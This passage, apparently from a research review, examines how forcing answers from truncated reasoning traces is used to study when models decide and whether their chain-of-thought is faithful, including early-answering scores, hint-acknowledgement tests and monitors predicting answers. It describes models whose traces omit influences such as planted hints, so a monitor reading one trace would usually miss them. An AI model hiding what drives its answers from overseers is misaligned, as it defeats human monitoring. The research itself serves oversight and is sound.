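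The last number in a finished response is often the answer, but in an unfinished trace it may be an intermediate result, a number copied from the question or a candidate that the model was about to reject. The last-number rule in *The Coupling Tax* has this weakness, and it can also credit a model with a right answer that the model was only trying out.

Searches make mistakes even on complete outputs:

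- *ABCD* (2026) reports four patterns for MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects. The main pattern worked on more than 95% of outputs for most models, but on only 70% to 80% for two DeepSeek models. The last resort was to take the final sentence.
- *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) examines a scoring program for mathematics problems in several languages. The program assumed that a full stop marks the decimal point, which can penalize French and German answers.
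- *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) compares a strict pattern with a language model as the program that reads the answers. On GSM8K, the score of one small model, Mistral-7B, rose by 42 points when a language model read its answers.

An answer request that returns a clear result avoids the search, but its settings also affect the score. In *The Coupling Tax*, the method with separate budgets scored 74.0% on MATH500 with 4,096 tokens of reasoning. It scored 78.8% when the researchers gave the answer 512 tokens and repeated the request if the program had to use its fallback rule. Some of the 4.8-point gain probably comes from answers that the program would otherwise have missed, and some from extra working in the longer answers.

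### The same traces with four answerers

Wang and colleagues ran the largest comparison of methods, collecting about 15,400 runs and testing four ways of answering when a trace hit the cap. In the first, they forced the model that wrote the trace to answer. In the second, the answer came from Jev, a TypeSafe AI model that scores a fixed list of options without writing text. The other two used OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, once through an interface that picks an option and once as an ordinary model that writes a short reply.

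Runs that finished within the cap kept their own answer under every method. The table shows average accuracy:

| Cap in tokens | Forced answer | Luna, picking an option | Jev |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.4% | 54.2% | 68.0% |
| 500 | 65.5% | 67.2% | 73.9% |
| 1,500 | 71.7% | 72.9% | 75.8% |
| 4,000 | 75.0% | 74.7% | 76.5% |
| 16,000 | 76.8% | 76.5% | 77.0% |
| 64,000 | 77.1% | 77.1% | 77.2% |

Uncapped runs scored 76.9%. The columns meet at the bottom mostly because a large cap cuts few traces.

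Jev, the decision model discussed earlier, beat forced answers at 1,500 tokens by 4.1 points overall and by 8.6 points on questions whose traces were cut off. After a correction for multiple tests, it was significantly better in 17 of the 35 pairings of model and benchmark and significantly worse in none. The overall gap was 9.2 points on GPQA's graduate science questions and 0.9 on the medical exam questions, where most traces finished within the cap.

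On the hardest third of the questions from one benchmark, SuperGPQA, the models scored 61.0% with no cap and 45.4% when forced to answer at 1,500 tokens. Jev scored 56.1% from the same truncated traces, so at least some of the 15.6-point loss depends on what produces the answer. A capped experiment could easily attribute the whole loss to the missing reasoning.

Jev may not be a better measure of what the reasoning model had worked out, because it can often answer correctly from the question alone. With no trace, Jev scored 68.0% and the reasoning models 53.4%. At 500 tokens, the models' forced answers were still less accurate than Jev's answers with no trace. An external reader that corrects the model's mistakes is useful to a company that wants right answers, but it introduces errors into a study of the model's behaviour.

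Wang and colleagues also checked whether Jev gained from reading less text. Forced answers used the whole prefix, while Jev saw only about the last 1,000 tokens. On 6,500 cut runs, they gave both answerers each length of text:

| Answerer | Whole prefix | Last 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Forced answer | 56.4% | 57.0% |
| Jev | 64.8% | 65.0% |

The gap was 8.4 points with the whole prefix and 8.0 points with the shorter text, so text length explains very little of the gap.

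How the answer was forced may explain more. The gap was 2.9 points for the five models that received a new request and 7.2 for the two whose answer the researchers started with "Answer:". On cut questions, the gaps were 6.9 and 12.8 points. But no model was tested with both methods, so the two with started answers, GPT-OSS 120B and GLM-5.3 Flash, might have done badly under either. Wang and colleagues make this point and add that another way of forcing the answer might do better. They also caution that Jev and the reasoning models differ in ability as well as interface, so the comparison can't show that Jev's design is the cause.

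### Changing only the request

The auction study by Khaleti and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of the request, because they read answers from the same traces in two ways. Their original method left the reasoning open and added a request for one option letter. The alternative inserted the end-of-thinking token, then added "Final answer: Option".

Each model's score was the share of the gap it closed between its own result without reasoning and the result of an exact calculator. The original and alternative requests were tested on the same 768 tokens of reasoning. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini-reasoning closed 42% of the gap with the original request and 84% with the alternative. On a second set of auctions, from a simulated advertising market, it rose from 24% to 81%.

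When the trace stated a choice, that choice was the best option 94% of the time. But the original request often produced an answer that contradicted it. The letter the model gave matched the stated choice in only 57% of cases, compared with 95% after the alternative request.

Four of the other five models gained between 5 and 14 points on the first set of auctions, and Qwen3-4B gained nothing. Khaleti and colleagues attribute the improvement to closing the reasoning, but the wording changed at the same time, so their experiment can't separate the two effects. Someone who tested only Qwen3-4B would have concluded that the request doesn't matter.

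Kou and colleagues changed the wording less and found smaller effects. They studied sentences such as "Some boys play", which listeners usually take to mean that not all boys do. They asked models whether the speaker believes this, both without reasoning and with different caps. With a cap of 1,024 tokens, Qwen3-8B chose "not all" less often than without reasoning. The drop was 21.8 points when the software added Qwen3's closing sentence, which mentions limited time, and 24.4 points when it only closed the trace.

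The format of the question mattered more. Kou and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no question with a choice of three answers and compared uncapped reasoning with no reasoning. For sentences with "or", reasoning lowered the rate of the everyday reading (only one of the two things is true) by 36.4 points in the yes-or-no format and by 13.8 points with three answers. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the word "some", more reasoning raised the rate of the everyday reading by 21.2 points in one format and lowered it by 5.1 in the other. The two questions also differed in meaning, because one was about what the speaker believes and the other about what follows from the sentence.

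There is much less evidence on whether cutting a trace mid-sentence does more harm than cutting it at the end of a sentence. Lanham and colleagues cut after whole sentences, Khaleti and colleagues cut at exact token counts, and Wang and colleagues moved some of their cuts back to a nearby line break. None of them tried both kinds of cut on the same traces. In the auction study, accuracy seems to depend on whether the model has finished the piece of work it is doing, rather than on whether the cut falls at the end of a sentence. When DeepSeek's 8B model or a Qwen model completed its list of expected profits between tokens 512 and 768, its answer was right 84% to 89% of the time.

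### When a passing thought becomes the answer

One of Khaleti and colleagues' traces is a real example of what happened in the invented run. Qwen3-4B calculated the profit for option A, which was the best bid, and A ranked first. The researchers cut the trace off while the model was working on option E and forced it to answer, and it gave C, the highest bid on the list. When they let the same trace continue, the model finished E and chose A.

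The recorded choice can also reflect an idea that the model is about to reject. Compared with no reasoning, Qwen3-8B took "some" to mean "not all" 37.2 points more often with a cap of 128 tokens and 28.2 points less often with no cap. The model tends to bring up this everyday meaning early in its traces, then drop it later after checking the sentence logically. Kou and colleagues describe each forced answer as the result of an intervention on the trace, not as a reading of a hidden interpretation. A researcher who tested only the 128-token cap would have reported that reasoning makes the model read "some" as people do, the opposite of the uncapped result.

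In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) forced an answer after every sentence of Qwen3 models' traces. On multiple-choice and numerical questions, the answer switched and then switched back within three sentences about three times per trace. Random sampling can't fully explain this, because on these questions they recorded the most probable answer each time.

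If a trace has 40 sentences and three such switches last two sentences each, a single cut at a random sentence has a 15% chance of landing in one, and the experimenter can't tell from that one answer whether it did.

A more specific worry is that forced answers favor the option the model discussed last. For a search that returns the last candidate, this is true by construction. For models, the evidence is indirect:

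- Boppana and colleagues compared forced answers with predictions from the model's internal activity. On general knowledge questions, forced answers from two distilled versions of R1, with 14B and 32B parameters, became worse at predicting the final answer in the second half of the trace, while the internal predictions did not. They suggest that the models may lean too heavily on whatever they are computing at the time.
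- *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that reasoning models acting as judges tend to prefer the answer placed last. Putting a phrase like "let me think about it" between the answers also pushed them towards the later one. This concerns the order of text in the question, not in an unfinished trace, and a model without a separate reasoning stage behaved similarly.
- In the auction study, the wrong answers of DeepSeek's 8B model and the Qwen models were no more likely to be the last option on the list. On the first set of auctions, the last option was only about half as likely as other wrong options. Its position on the list may differ from its position in the trace, however.

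To test the idea directly, someone could write two versions of a prefix with the same content, one ending on A and the other on B, and compare the forced answers.

### Checking the extraction

The most informative control is to let the model stop by itself, then force an answer from the whole trace and compare it with the model's own answer. Any disagreement comes from the extraction. If the two answers differ in 10% of finished runs, the extraction method alone could produce a 10% change in behaviour at an earlier cut.

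Wang and colleagues used Jev to read answers from the last 1,000 tokens of finished traces. It picked the same option as the reasoning model in 99.1% of cases on average, but in only 94.2% for MiniMax M3 on one medical benchmark. Jev alone was right in 77 cases and the reasoning model alone in 14, so Jev was probably correcting the reasoning model in some of the disagreements.

The control also helps detect formatting faults. GPT-6 Luna's written replies scored 74.0% on finished traces and 77.0% after one more attempt with a longer limit. At the other cuts, the extra attempt changed accuracy by at most 0.4 points. Without the extra attempt, Luna would have seemed to lose accuracy at the end of the trace.

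Passing this test doesn't show that a method works earlier in the trace, because an unfinished trace may not state a conclusion, as a finished one usually does. A method can also be checked at the start of the trace, against the model's answers with reasoning switched off. When Kou and colleagues forced an answer from an empty prefix, Qwen3-8B chose "not all" 35.8% of the time, close to the 38.8% it gave with reasoning switched off.

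An experimenter can vary the wording of the request for an answer. Testing two or three wordings, including one that starts the answer for the model and one that lets it reply in free text, would have exposed the problem with Phi-4-mini-reasoning. If the behaviour rate differs by 15 points between wordings, a 10-point difference between caps is weak evidence that the cap changed the behaviour.

Offering "undecided" as an answer shows how many of the recorded choices the model made only because it had to. Boppana and colleagues gave this option to a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which predicted the final answer from a partial trace. They told it not to solve the question or treat the mention of an option as a preference for it, and to reply "N/A" if the text gave no clear direction. Gemini may report no view when the model that wrote the trace favors an option but hasn't written that down,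 which is the opposite error from a forced choice.

Cutting a trace at several nearby points can distinguish a lasting change of answer from a brief one. Datta and colleagues accept a new answer only after it has stayed the same for a set number of consecutive sentences. This filters out answers the model considers only briefly, but it requires several forced answers per trace and assumes that short-lived answers aren't real changes of mind.

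When the trace contains intermediate results, a program can also compare them with the forced answer. Khaleti and colleagues flagged every answer that disagreed with the profits written in the trace. Depending on the model, 58% to 89% of the flagged answers were wrong, and the flagged answers included 53% to 88% of all wrong answers. Flagging the answers with the lowest letter probability worked less well, so a confident forced answer can still contradict the reasoning before it.

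A second reader is useful if the experimenter also gives it the question without the trace. If it picks the same option with and without the trace, its agreement with the forced answer may come from its own knowledge and is weak evidence about the trace.

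## Early answering as a test of whether stated reasoning matters

A reasoning trace helps someone check a model only if it is *faithful*, meaning that it accurately represents the process behind the model's answer. A trace can read well and still be unfaithful. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), models answering ordinary questions showed systematic biases that their traces never mentioned. Reasoning models were generally more faithful than others, but their traces also left out such biases.

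*Post-hoc reasoning* is reasoning that a model writes after it has settled on its conclusion. In the invented run, the model might have settled on B from the start, and its 1,200 tokens would then justify B without having led to it. Lanham and colleagues proposed *early answering* to detect this. If the model has settled on its answer halfway through, cutting off the second half shouldn't change the answer.

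### The original experiment

The model was an assistant with 175 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The eight tasks ranged from easy school science to algebra. The researchers compared the answer forced after each sentence with the answer from the full trace. They requested the answer in the same way at every cut, including the last, so the wording of the request can't explain differences between cuts.

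To get one number per task, they plotted the share of matching answers against the share of the trace that the model could see. The *area over the curve* (AOC) is the area between this curve and the line at 100%, and it is zero if the forced answer always matches.

Suppose that the traces have four sentences, and that the forced answers match the final ones in 60%, 70%, 80%, 95% and 100% of cases after zero, one, two, three and four sentences. The trapezoid rule, a standard way to estimate an area, averages each neighbouring pair:

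(65 + 75 + 87.5 + 97.5) ÷ 4 = 81.25%,

so the AOC is 1 − 0.8125, or about 0.19. Lanham and colleagues calculated the AOC separately for each trace length and weighted the results by how common each length was.

The AOC can't reach 1 in practice, because guesses sometimes match the final answer by luck. A model that guessed among five options until it had the last of four sentences would match 20% of the time at the first four cuts, which gives an AOC of 0.70.

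The table shows their results, along with the AOC from a second test in which they planted a mistake in the trace.

| Task | AOC, cutting | AOC, planted mistake | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
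| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 90% |
| ARC Easy (easy school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

On the three science tasks, having the reasoning trace changed the model's answer less than 10% of the time. On AQuA, it changed the answer more than 60% of the time, and the share of early answers that matched the full-trace answer stayed low until the last two sentences of the trace.

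Lanham and colleagues were surprised that the AOC had little to do with how much reasoning improved accuracy. On LogiQA, reasoning changed many answers but raised accuracy by only one point, so it must have spoiled about as many answers as it corrected. The figures in the table give a correlation of 0.72 between AOC and the gain in accuracy, but without AQuA it is −0.10. The correlation between AOC and accuracy *without* reasoning is −0.94, so the better the model did on a task without a trace, the less the trace tended to change its answers.

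Lanham and colleagues then compared models from 810 million to 175 billion parameters. They cut the reasoning only before its first sentence, because the results of that cut predicted the full results well. On seven of the eight tasks, the 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the largest model did. On sums of 2 to 16 numbers, the answers with and without reasoning matched more often as the models got larger and as the sums got easier. They concluded that a model's reasoning seems to be faithful only when the model is capable enough for the task but not too capable, and suggested using smaller models where faithful reasoning matters.

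The traces were very short, with 89% of them between three and six sentences long, whereas current reasoning models often write thousands of tokens. One sentence was a quarter of a typical trace.

### From an unchanged answer to distrust

The argument from an unchanged answer to doubts about the trace has four steps:

1. The forced answer from a prefix matches the answer from the full trace.
2. So the text after the cut didn't change the answer.
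3. So that text was post-hoc, because the model had settled on its answer before writing it.
4. So there is less reason to trust that text as an account of how the model reached the answer.

The move to the second step is safe only if "the answer" means the most likely option. Suppose that halfway through the trace the model gives A a probability of 55% and B 45%, and that by the end it gives A 98%. The two answers match, although the second half removed nearly all the doubt. Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*, keep this information by measuring how far the probability of the final answer falls when they cut the trace:

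score = log p(answer | question, full trace) − log p(answer | question, prefix).

In the example the score is log(0.98 ÷ 0.55) = 0.58, while counting matching answers would show no effect. For a version of Qwen3-8B that they had trained only for accuracy, the average score was 3.47 on GSM8K's arithmetic problems and 0.15 on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several facts. A cut with the average score made the final answer about 32 times less likely on the arithmetic and 1.2 times less likely on the yes-or-no questions. Part of that gap comes from the type of answer. An even guess between yes and no already gives the final answer a probability of 0.5, so the score can't go much above 0.7 unless the model favors the other answer when cut off.

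The inference to the third step ignores the possibility that the model is checking its answer. Suppose a model finds an answer in the first half of its trace and checks it in the second half, and the check overturns 5 answers out of 100. Answers forced at the halfway point will then match the final answers in 95% of cases. But the model hadn't settled on its answer in those 95 traces, since a failed check would have changed it.

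The final step is the weakest, and Lanham and colleagues made only modest claims about it. Post-hoc reasoning can be faithful. For example, a teacher who already knows the answer to a sum can still write out exactly how she worked it out. Reasoning that isn't post-hoc can also be unfaithful, as when the model does useful work that the words don't describe. The researchers tested for this by replacing the traces with rows of dots, which gave no gain in accuracy, and by paraphrasing the traces, which left accuracy almost the same. They meant each test to rule out one way a trace could be unfaithful, not to prove that the trace was faithful.

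### Easy questions and skilled models

When each question has one right answer, a model that is right on a share p of questions without reasoning and a share q with it must give the same answer both ways on at least p + q − 1 of them. For ARC Easy, that is 0.96 + 0.96 − 1 = 92%, so reasoning could have changed the model's answer on at most 8% of the questions, even if the model relied on every word of it. The minimum is 78% for ARC Challenge and 39% for MMLU, and there is no minimum for AQuA. This explains much of the difference between the science tasks and the algebra task in how often the answers match.

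The same limit affects comparisons between models of different sizes. A larger model is usually right more often without reasoning, so its answers with and without reasoning match more often, and it would seem less faithful even if it used its trace in the same way. Comparing models with the same accuracy would remove this effect.

*Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (Bentham, Stringham and Marasović, 2024) repeated the size comparison on three families of open models. The smallest models also had high match rates, because they tended to pick the same letter whatever the question. In the Pythia family, the match rate fell as models grew to 1 billion parameters and rose after that. The Llama 2 models, which start at 7 billion, showed only the rise. The 13-billion figure was therefore not a general threshold.

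To correct for models' preference for certain answer letters, they divided the match rate by how often the model picked the same letter when it answered without reasoning and the options were shuffled. This flattened the curve for the Pythia models. The corrected score also followed accuracy closely (R² = 0.74, up from 0.025 before the correction), and they took this as a reason to doubt the measure.

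Part of that link with accuracy comes from the correction itself. A model that knows the right answer picks a different letter when the right answer moves, as in this invented comparison with four options:

| | Weak model that nearly always picks C | Strong model that is nearly always right |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer with and without reasoning | 90% | 90% |
| Same letter after shuffling | 90% | about 25% |
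| Corrected score | 1.0 | about 3.6 |

The strong model scores higher because it is accurate, regardless of the role its reasoning plays. The 0.74 figure is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. But the objection about skill doesn't depend on that figure, because the minimum match rate also applies to the uncorrected measure.

### Matching answers can hide reliance on the trace

A match between the early and final answers shows at most that the model didn't need the text after the cut. Suppose a model matches its final answer 20% of the time with no trace and 100% of the time after one sentence of four. It depends heavily on that first sentence, yet its AOC is only 0.10, about the same as for TruthfulQA in the original study.

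Cutting the trace before its first sentence has a different weakness. A model that can answer without a trace may still use a trace when it has one. In the same way, a person who can do a sum in their head may do it on paper, and the written sum is then a faithful record of how they got the answer.

Removing single sentences has the same problem. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, deleted one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 recent models. DeepSeek-V3.2 gained 55 points on GSM8K from reasoning, but deleting a sentence changed its answer only 3.6% of the time. They conclude that the content of the individual steps matters little in such cases. Another possible explanation is that the trace repeats itself. If one sentence computes 24 + 6 = 30 and the next computes 30 × 2 = 60, the model can do without the first because the second also contains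 the 30.

At the other extreme, Basu and Chakraborty probably counted many runs that returned no readable label as changed answers. When OpenAI's o4-mini classified film reviews as positive or negative, it changed its answer after 88.3% of the deletions, which they take as a sign of genuine reasoning. When it saw a single sentence of its reasoning, it gave its original answer only 1.6% of the time. A model that guessed between the two labels would give its original answer about half the time in both tests.

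Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, separate three properties that a faithful trace should have:

- *Sufficiency*: someone who reads only the trace can tell what the answer will be.
- *Completeness*: once the trace is known, the question adds almost nothing more about the answer.
- *Necessity*: changing the trace changes the answer.

Early answering tests only whether a model needs its stated reasoning to reach its answer. To check whether tests of this kind identify the more faithful model, researchers gave Qwen3-8B and a 14B model trained on R1's outputs science questions with a hint in the prompt, and kept the cases where the hint changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in its trace in 89.4% of these cases, and the other model did so in 54.3%. But when the researchers blocked each model's access to its trace while it answered, the answer probabilities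 shifted less for Qwen3-8B, so the test wrongly ranked it as the less faithful model. This is likely because a model can take the hint straight from the prompt, which makes the trace unnecessary even when the model acknowledges the hint there.

### Changed answers and interruption

Researchers usually conclude that a model relied on the missing text if its answer changes after a cut, but the interruption could also cause the change. Asking for an answer can itself produce a choice that contradicts the trace, as the auction study showed.

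On AQuA, the forced answers rarely matched the model's final answer before the last two sentences of reasoning, probably because the model hadn't finished its calculation. This is good evidence that it hadn't settled on an answer earlier, but not that it needed four sentences, since it might have reached the same answer in two if it had planned to stop there. The AOC can therefore overstate how much reasoning a question takes.

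Defenders of truncation reply that the alternative, planting an error in the reasoning, is worse. In the other test by Lanham and colleagues, a language model rewrote one sentence of the reasoning to contain an error, and the assistant continued from there. One question says that 30% of a population own a TV and 24% of those own at least four, and asks what share of the population own at least four. The right answer is 7.2%. When 24% was changed to 20%, the assistant calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%. A model may react to a planted sentence because it is out of place as well as because of what it says. Swaroop and colleagues measure truncation alongside their own planted steps because it avoids the effects of an unnatural or inconsistent step.

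In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), cutting the last part of a trace usually changed fewer answers than planting an error did, and models often copied a wrong final value that the researchers had inserted. Planted errors may therefore partly measure a tendency to copy the latest figure. In the original study, the two tests ranked the tasks in almost the same order, so the choice of test mattered little there.

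Truncating a reasoning trace adds no false statements, but it still makes the text unnatural. The trace has no conclusion, and a request for an answer follows at a point where one would not normally appear.

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, combine the two methods by corrupting one step, cutting everything after it, and measuring the fall in the model's confidence. In three small models, the fall was largest when the corrupted step was 70% to 85% of the way through the chain, and they conclude that later steps contribute little. But since nothing follows the corrupted step, a late error is also closer to the answer, which may explain part of the peak. On a set of logic puzzles, Google's Gemma 2 was right 99% of the time and became more confident when they corrupted its reasoning.

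### Splitting a question into parts

Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, used the test to compare ways of reasoning. Their model shared its base with Anthropic's Claude 1.3, and they gave it 300 questions from each of four tasks. It reasoned in one of three ways:

- in ordinary step-by-step prose
- by writing smaller questions and answering them one after another in the same text
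- by writing smaller questions, each of which it answered in a separate conversation without seeing the original question (*factored decomposition*)

Their truncation score is the AOC in percentage points, averaged over all traces. The table also shows how often the answer changed after a planted mistake and how far accuracy fell when the user suggested a wrong answer.

| | Prose | Smaller questions, same text | Factored decomposition |
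|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Truncation score | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by a planted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Fall in accuracy after a wrong suggestion | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

This comparison is fairer than one between models of different sizes because the model and the questions stay the same, but accuracy still drops. The tests also give different results for reasoning through smaller questions in the same text. Compared with prose reasoning, it looks about as faithful when the researchers cut the reasoning short, much more faithful when they plant a mistake, and less faithful when a user suggests a wrong answer. Radhakrishnan and colleagues scaled and averaged the scores, and this method scored better than prose overall, but they don't claim to know which test matters most.

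The high truncation score for factored decomposition also has two possible causes. The model may rely more on the answers to its smaller questions, or a partial list of those answers may do less to settle the original question than partial prose does.

### Traces with thousands of tokens

Reasoning models write traces that explore several approaches and return to earlier steps, so a sentence in the trace is much further from the answer than it was in 2023. Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025) tested six such models in *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*. They inserted a step near the start, middle or end of the trace, rather than cutting the trace short, and let the model continue. The inserted step might, for example, swap the letters of the options. They counted a trace as faithful if the model either followed the swap and changed its letter to match, or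 explicitly rejected the swap and kept its answer.

On GPQA's science questions, the models did this in 46% to 58% of cases on average. They did it more often when the inserted step looked like a change of mind than when it looked like ordinary reasoning (69% versus 40% for QwQ-32B with swapped letters). A long trace therefore contains some steps that affect the conclusion and others that the model ignores, and cutting the trace at a single point can't show which are which.

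Xiong and colleagues also changed the conclusion of a trace and compared the model's immediate answer with the one it gave when it could explain first. They found that models often added reasoning of their own after the trace, which is the leakage described earlier.

Model size seems to matter for reasoning models too. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* found that larger models depended less on the last part of the trace and more on earlier steps. The paper suggests that larger models may remember the answers, or may finish the reasoning internally when part of the trace is missing. Truncation alone can't distinguish between these explanations, which have very different implications for someone monitoring the model.

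Forced answers along a long trace can also show when a model arrives at its answer, which the next section covers.

### Tests of the tests

Nobody can observe a model's real reasoning, so it is hard to check whether a faithfulness test works. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, created cases where they knew which explanations were faithful. They gave one copy of a model the false belief that Berlin is the capital of France and another the false belief that London is. Both copies should say that Paris isn't the capital, but "because Berlin is" is a faithful explanation only for the first copy. A good test should score that explanation higher for the first copy than for the second.

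The researchers tried seven measures, including early answering, and each often failed to beat a random choice. Measures that recorded the change in probability did better than those that recorded only whether the answer changed. Ties probably explain some of this, because a yes-or-no measure often gives both explanations the same score, and the comparison counts a tie as a failure. Most of the explanations were short texts the researchers had constructed, so the result may not apply to long traces.

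Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, compared automatic measures with human judgements of which traces were unfaithful. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, the measures scored between 0.63 and 0.67 on questions that the model got right. On questions that it got wrong, which included 69% of the unfaithful traces, none did detectably better than chance. Guessing that every wrong answer had an unfaithful trace scored 0.70 overall, at least as high as any of these measures. A language model that read the traces scored 0.78.

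Other critics think researchers have overstated how unfaithful traces are. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), Zaman and Srivastava argue that a trace which leaves something out may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, since no short text can record everything a model computes. They gave three small models questions with added hints, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A". When a hint changed a model's answer, at least 80% of the traces didn't mention it. But in some of these cases, replacing the trace with three dots changed the answer, so the trace still had an effect. They also estimated that part of the hint's influence passed through traces that never mentioned it.

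They then took up to 16 traces per question. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one trace mentioned the hint rose to about 90% for one model and stayed below 50% for the other two. They interpreted the rise as evidence of incompleteness. But a 13% chance of a mention in each trace would be enough to produce the higher figure, since 1 − 0.87¹⁶ is 89%. At that rate, someone monitoring the model, who normally sees one trace, would miss the hint about seven times out of eight. When the researchers hid the hint in the formatting of the question, taking more traces barely raised the chance of a mention.

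This dispute is partly due to the two methods measuring different properties. Truncation tests whether the text affects the answer, and a hint tests whether the text discloses what affected it, so a trace can pass either test and fail the other.

### Choosing questions that can give an answer

Some of these problems come from the choice of questions, which researchers can control. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) points to work suggesting that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. Early answering is therefore most informative on questions that the model usually gets wrong without a trace, because the forced answers are then more likely to differ from the final ones. If a model solves 60 of 100 questions directly and 80 with reasoning, the 60 easy ones mostly add matches that would have occurred without the reasoning. Researchers should use separate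 runs to select the other 40, or they will include some questions only because the model missed them once by chance.

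## What a forced answer shows about when the model decided

Researchers have drawn three conclusions when a forced answer matches the model's final answer. The most cautious is that the model could already answer when its reasoning was cut off, and this is the only one that a single forced answer tests directly. Some go further and say that the model had already decided, which Lanham and colleagues' idea of post-hoc reasoning requires. Others say that the rest of the trace did nothing, which would justify stopping the model early to save tokens.

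Researchers estimate when a model decided by looking for the *commitment point*, the earliest prefix of its reasoning from which forcing an answer produces the answer of interest. They don't agree on which answer that is, or on whether forcing an answer from every later prefix must produce it too.

### Where the commitment point falls

Parekh and Goyal (2026), in *Drop the Act*, date the model's decision to the first prefix whose forced answer is correct. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) uses the first prefix whose forced answer matches the model's own final answer. Liu and Wang (2025), in *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning*, also require that the answer never change again. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, looks for the first prefix from which every later forced answer is correct.

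Suppose that researchers force an answer from the invented run every 100 tokens. With no trace, the model happens to guess B. From token 100 to token 700 it gives A, and from token 800 it gives B, its final answer. The four rules date the decision very differently:

| Rule | If B is correct | If A is correct |
|---|---|---|
| First correct answer (Parekh and Goyal) | 0 tokens | 100 tokens |
| First match with the final answer (*Stop When Reasoning Converges*) | 0 tokens | 0 tokens |
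| Lasting match with the final answer (Liu and Wang) | 800 tokens | 800 tokens |
| Lasting correct answer (Dalton) | 800 tokens | never |

Rules that accept the first match can mistake a lucky guess for a decision. If forced answers were independent guesses among four options, at least one of five cuts would match any given option 76% of the time (1 − 0.75⁵). The real chance is lower because forced answers from neighbouring cuts resemble each other, but adding cuts to a trace can move the first match earlier and never later.

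Published figures differ in the direction the table suggests. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* uses the first match and reports that 41% to 52% of reasoning tokens came after the commitment point, across five models and five benchmarks. Liu and Wang used the lasting match on a 32B Qwen model trained on R1's outputs. They found that the commitment point most often fell near the start of the trace on simple factual questions, about 80% of the way through on GSM8K and MATH500, and about 90% on GPQA and AIME. The two studies used different models and questions, so the matching rule can't explain the whole gap.

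### A model that could answer but had not decided

Dalton's addition experiments distinguish between a model having an answer available and having settled on it. Two versions of the open model Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, saved early and late in its post-training, solved 100 sums of two-digit or four-digit numbers. Each version answered first with no reasoning, then from two-thirds of the reasoning it had written, and then from all of it.

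| Reasoning before the answer | Early version correct | Late version correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 98% |
| First two-thirds | 19% | 17% |
| All | 89% | 95% |

The models could do nearly all the sums before they started reasoning, but someone who forced an answer only at the two-thirds point would conclude that they couldn't yet do them. For a 7B model doing sums, answers were much worse with a partial trace than with none. Dalton suggests that a half-finished calculation makes the model more likely to answer with an intermediate result, such as the digit for one column. The capped experiments behind the claim that unfinished reasoning misleads models did not compare partial reasoning with none.

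Being able to give the right answer at the start didn't mean the model had decided on it either, because flawed reasoning could override it. On ten problems that both versions could solve directly, the early version's reasoning ended in a wrong answer. When Dalton gave both versions that complete reasoning, the early version repeated the wrong answer on all ten problems and the late version on seven.

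On a separate set of four-digit and six-digit sums, the forced answers again started well, got worse and recovered near the end. Halfway through the reasoning, at most 18.8% of runs had reached an answer that stayed correct, no matter which version wrote the reasoning or which one answered.

A model that guesses right and then checks is harder to classify, because its forced answers are the same at every cut. In the last section's example, checks overturned 5 answers out of 100. For the other 95 traces, every rule based on the model's final answer puts the commitment point before the checks, when the answer was still provisional.

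Real traces contain many checks of this kind. *First Try Matters* (2025) reports that over 90% of the reflections in long traces confirmed the candidate answer instead of correcting it. Most checks therefore pass, but the model could still rely on every one of them.

Forced answers can also make a decision seem to happen later than it did. *Thought Anchors* (2025) forced 100 answers after each sentence of a trace and measured how much the distribution of answers changed. Sentences that carried out a calculation changed it most. But an earlier sentence, such as one that chose the method, may already have determined the result of the calculation.

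### Three readings of the same trace

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana and colleagues compared forced answers with two other ways of predicting the final answer from a prefix. One was a *probe*, a small classifier trained on the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally. The other was the monitor described earlier, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which saw only the text. They tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on MMLU-Redux, a corrected set of exam questions that mostly test recall, and on GPQA's hardest questions.

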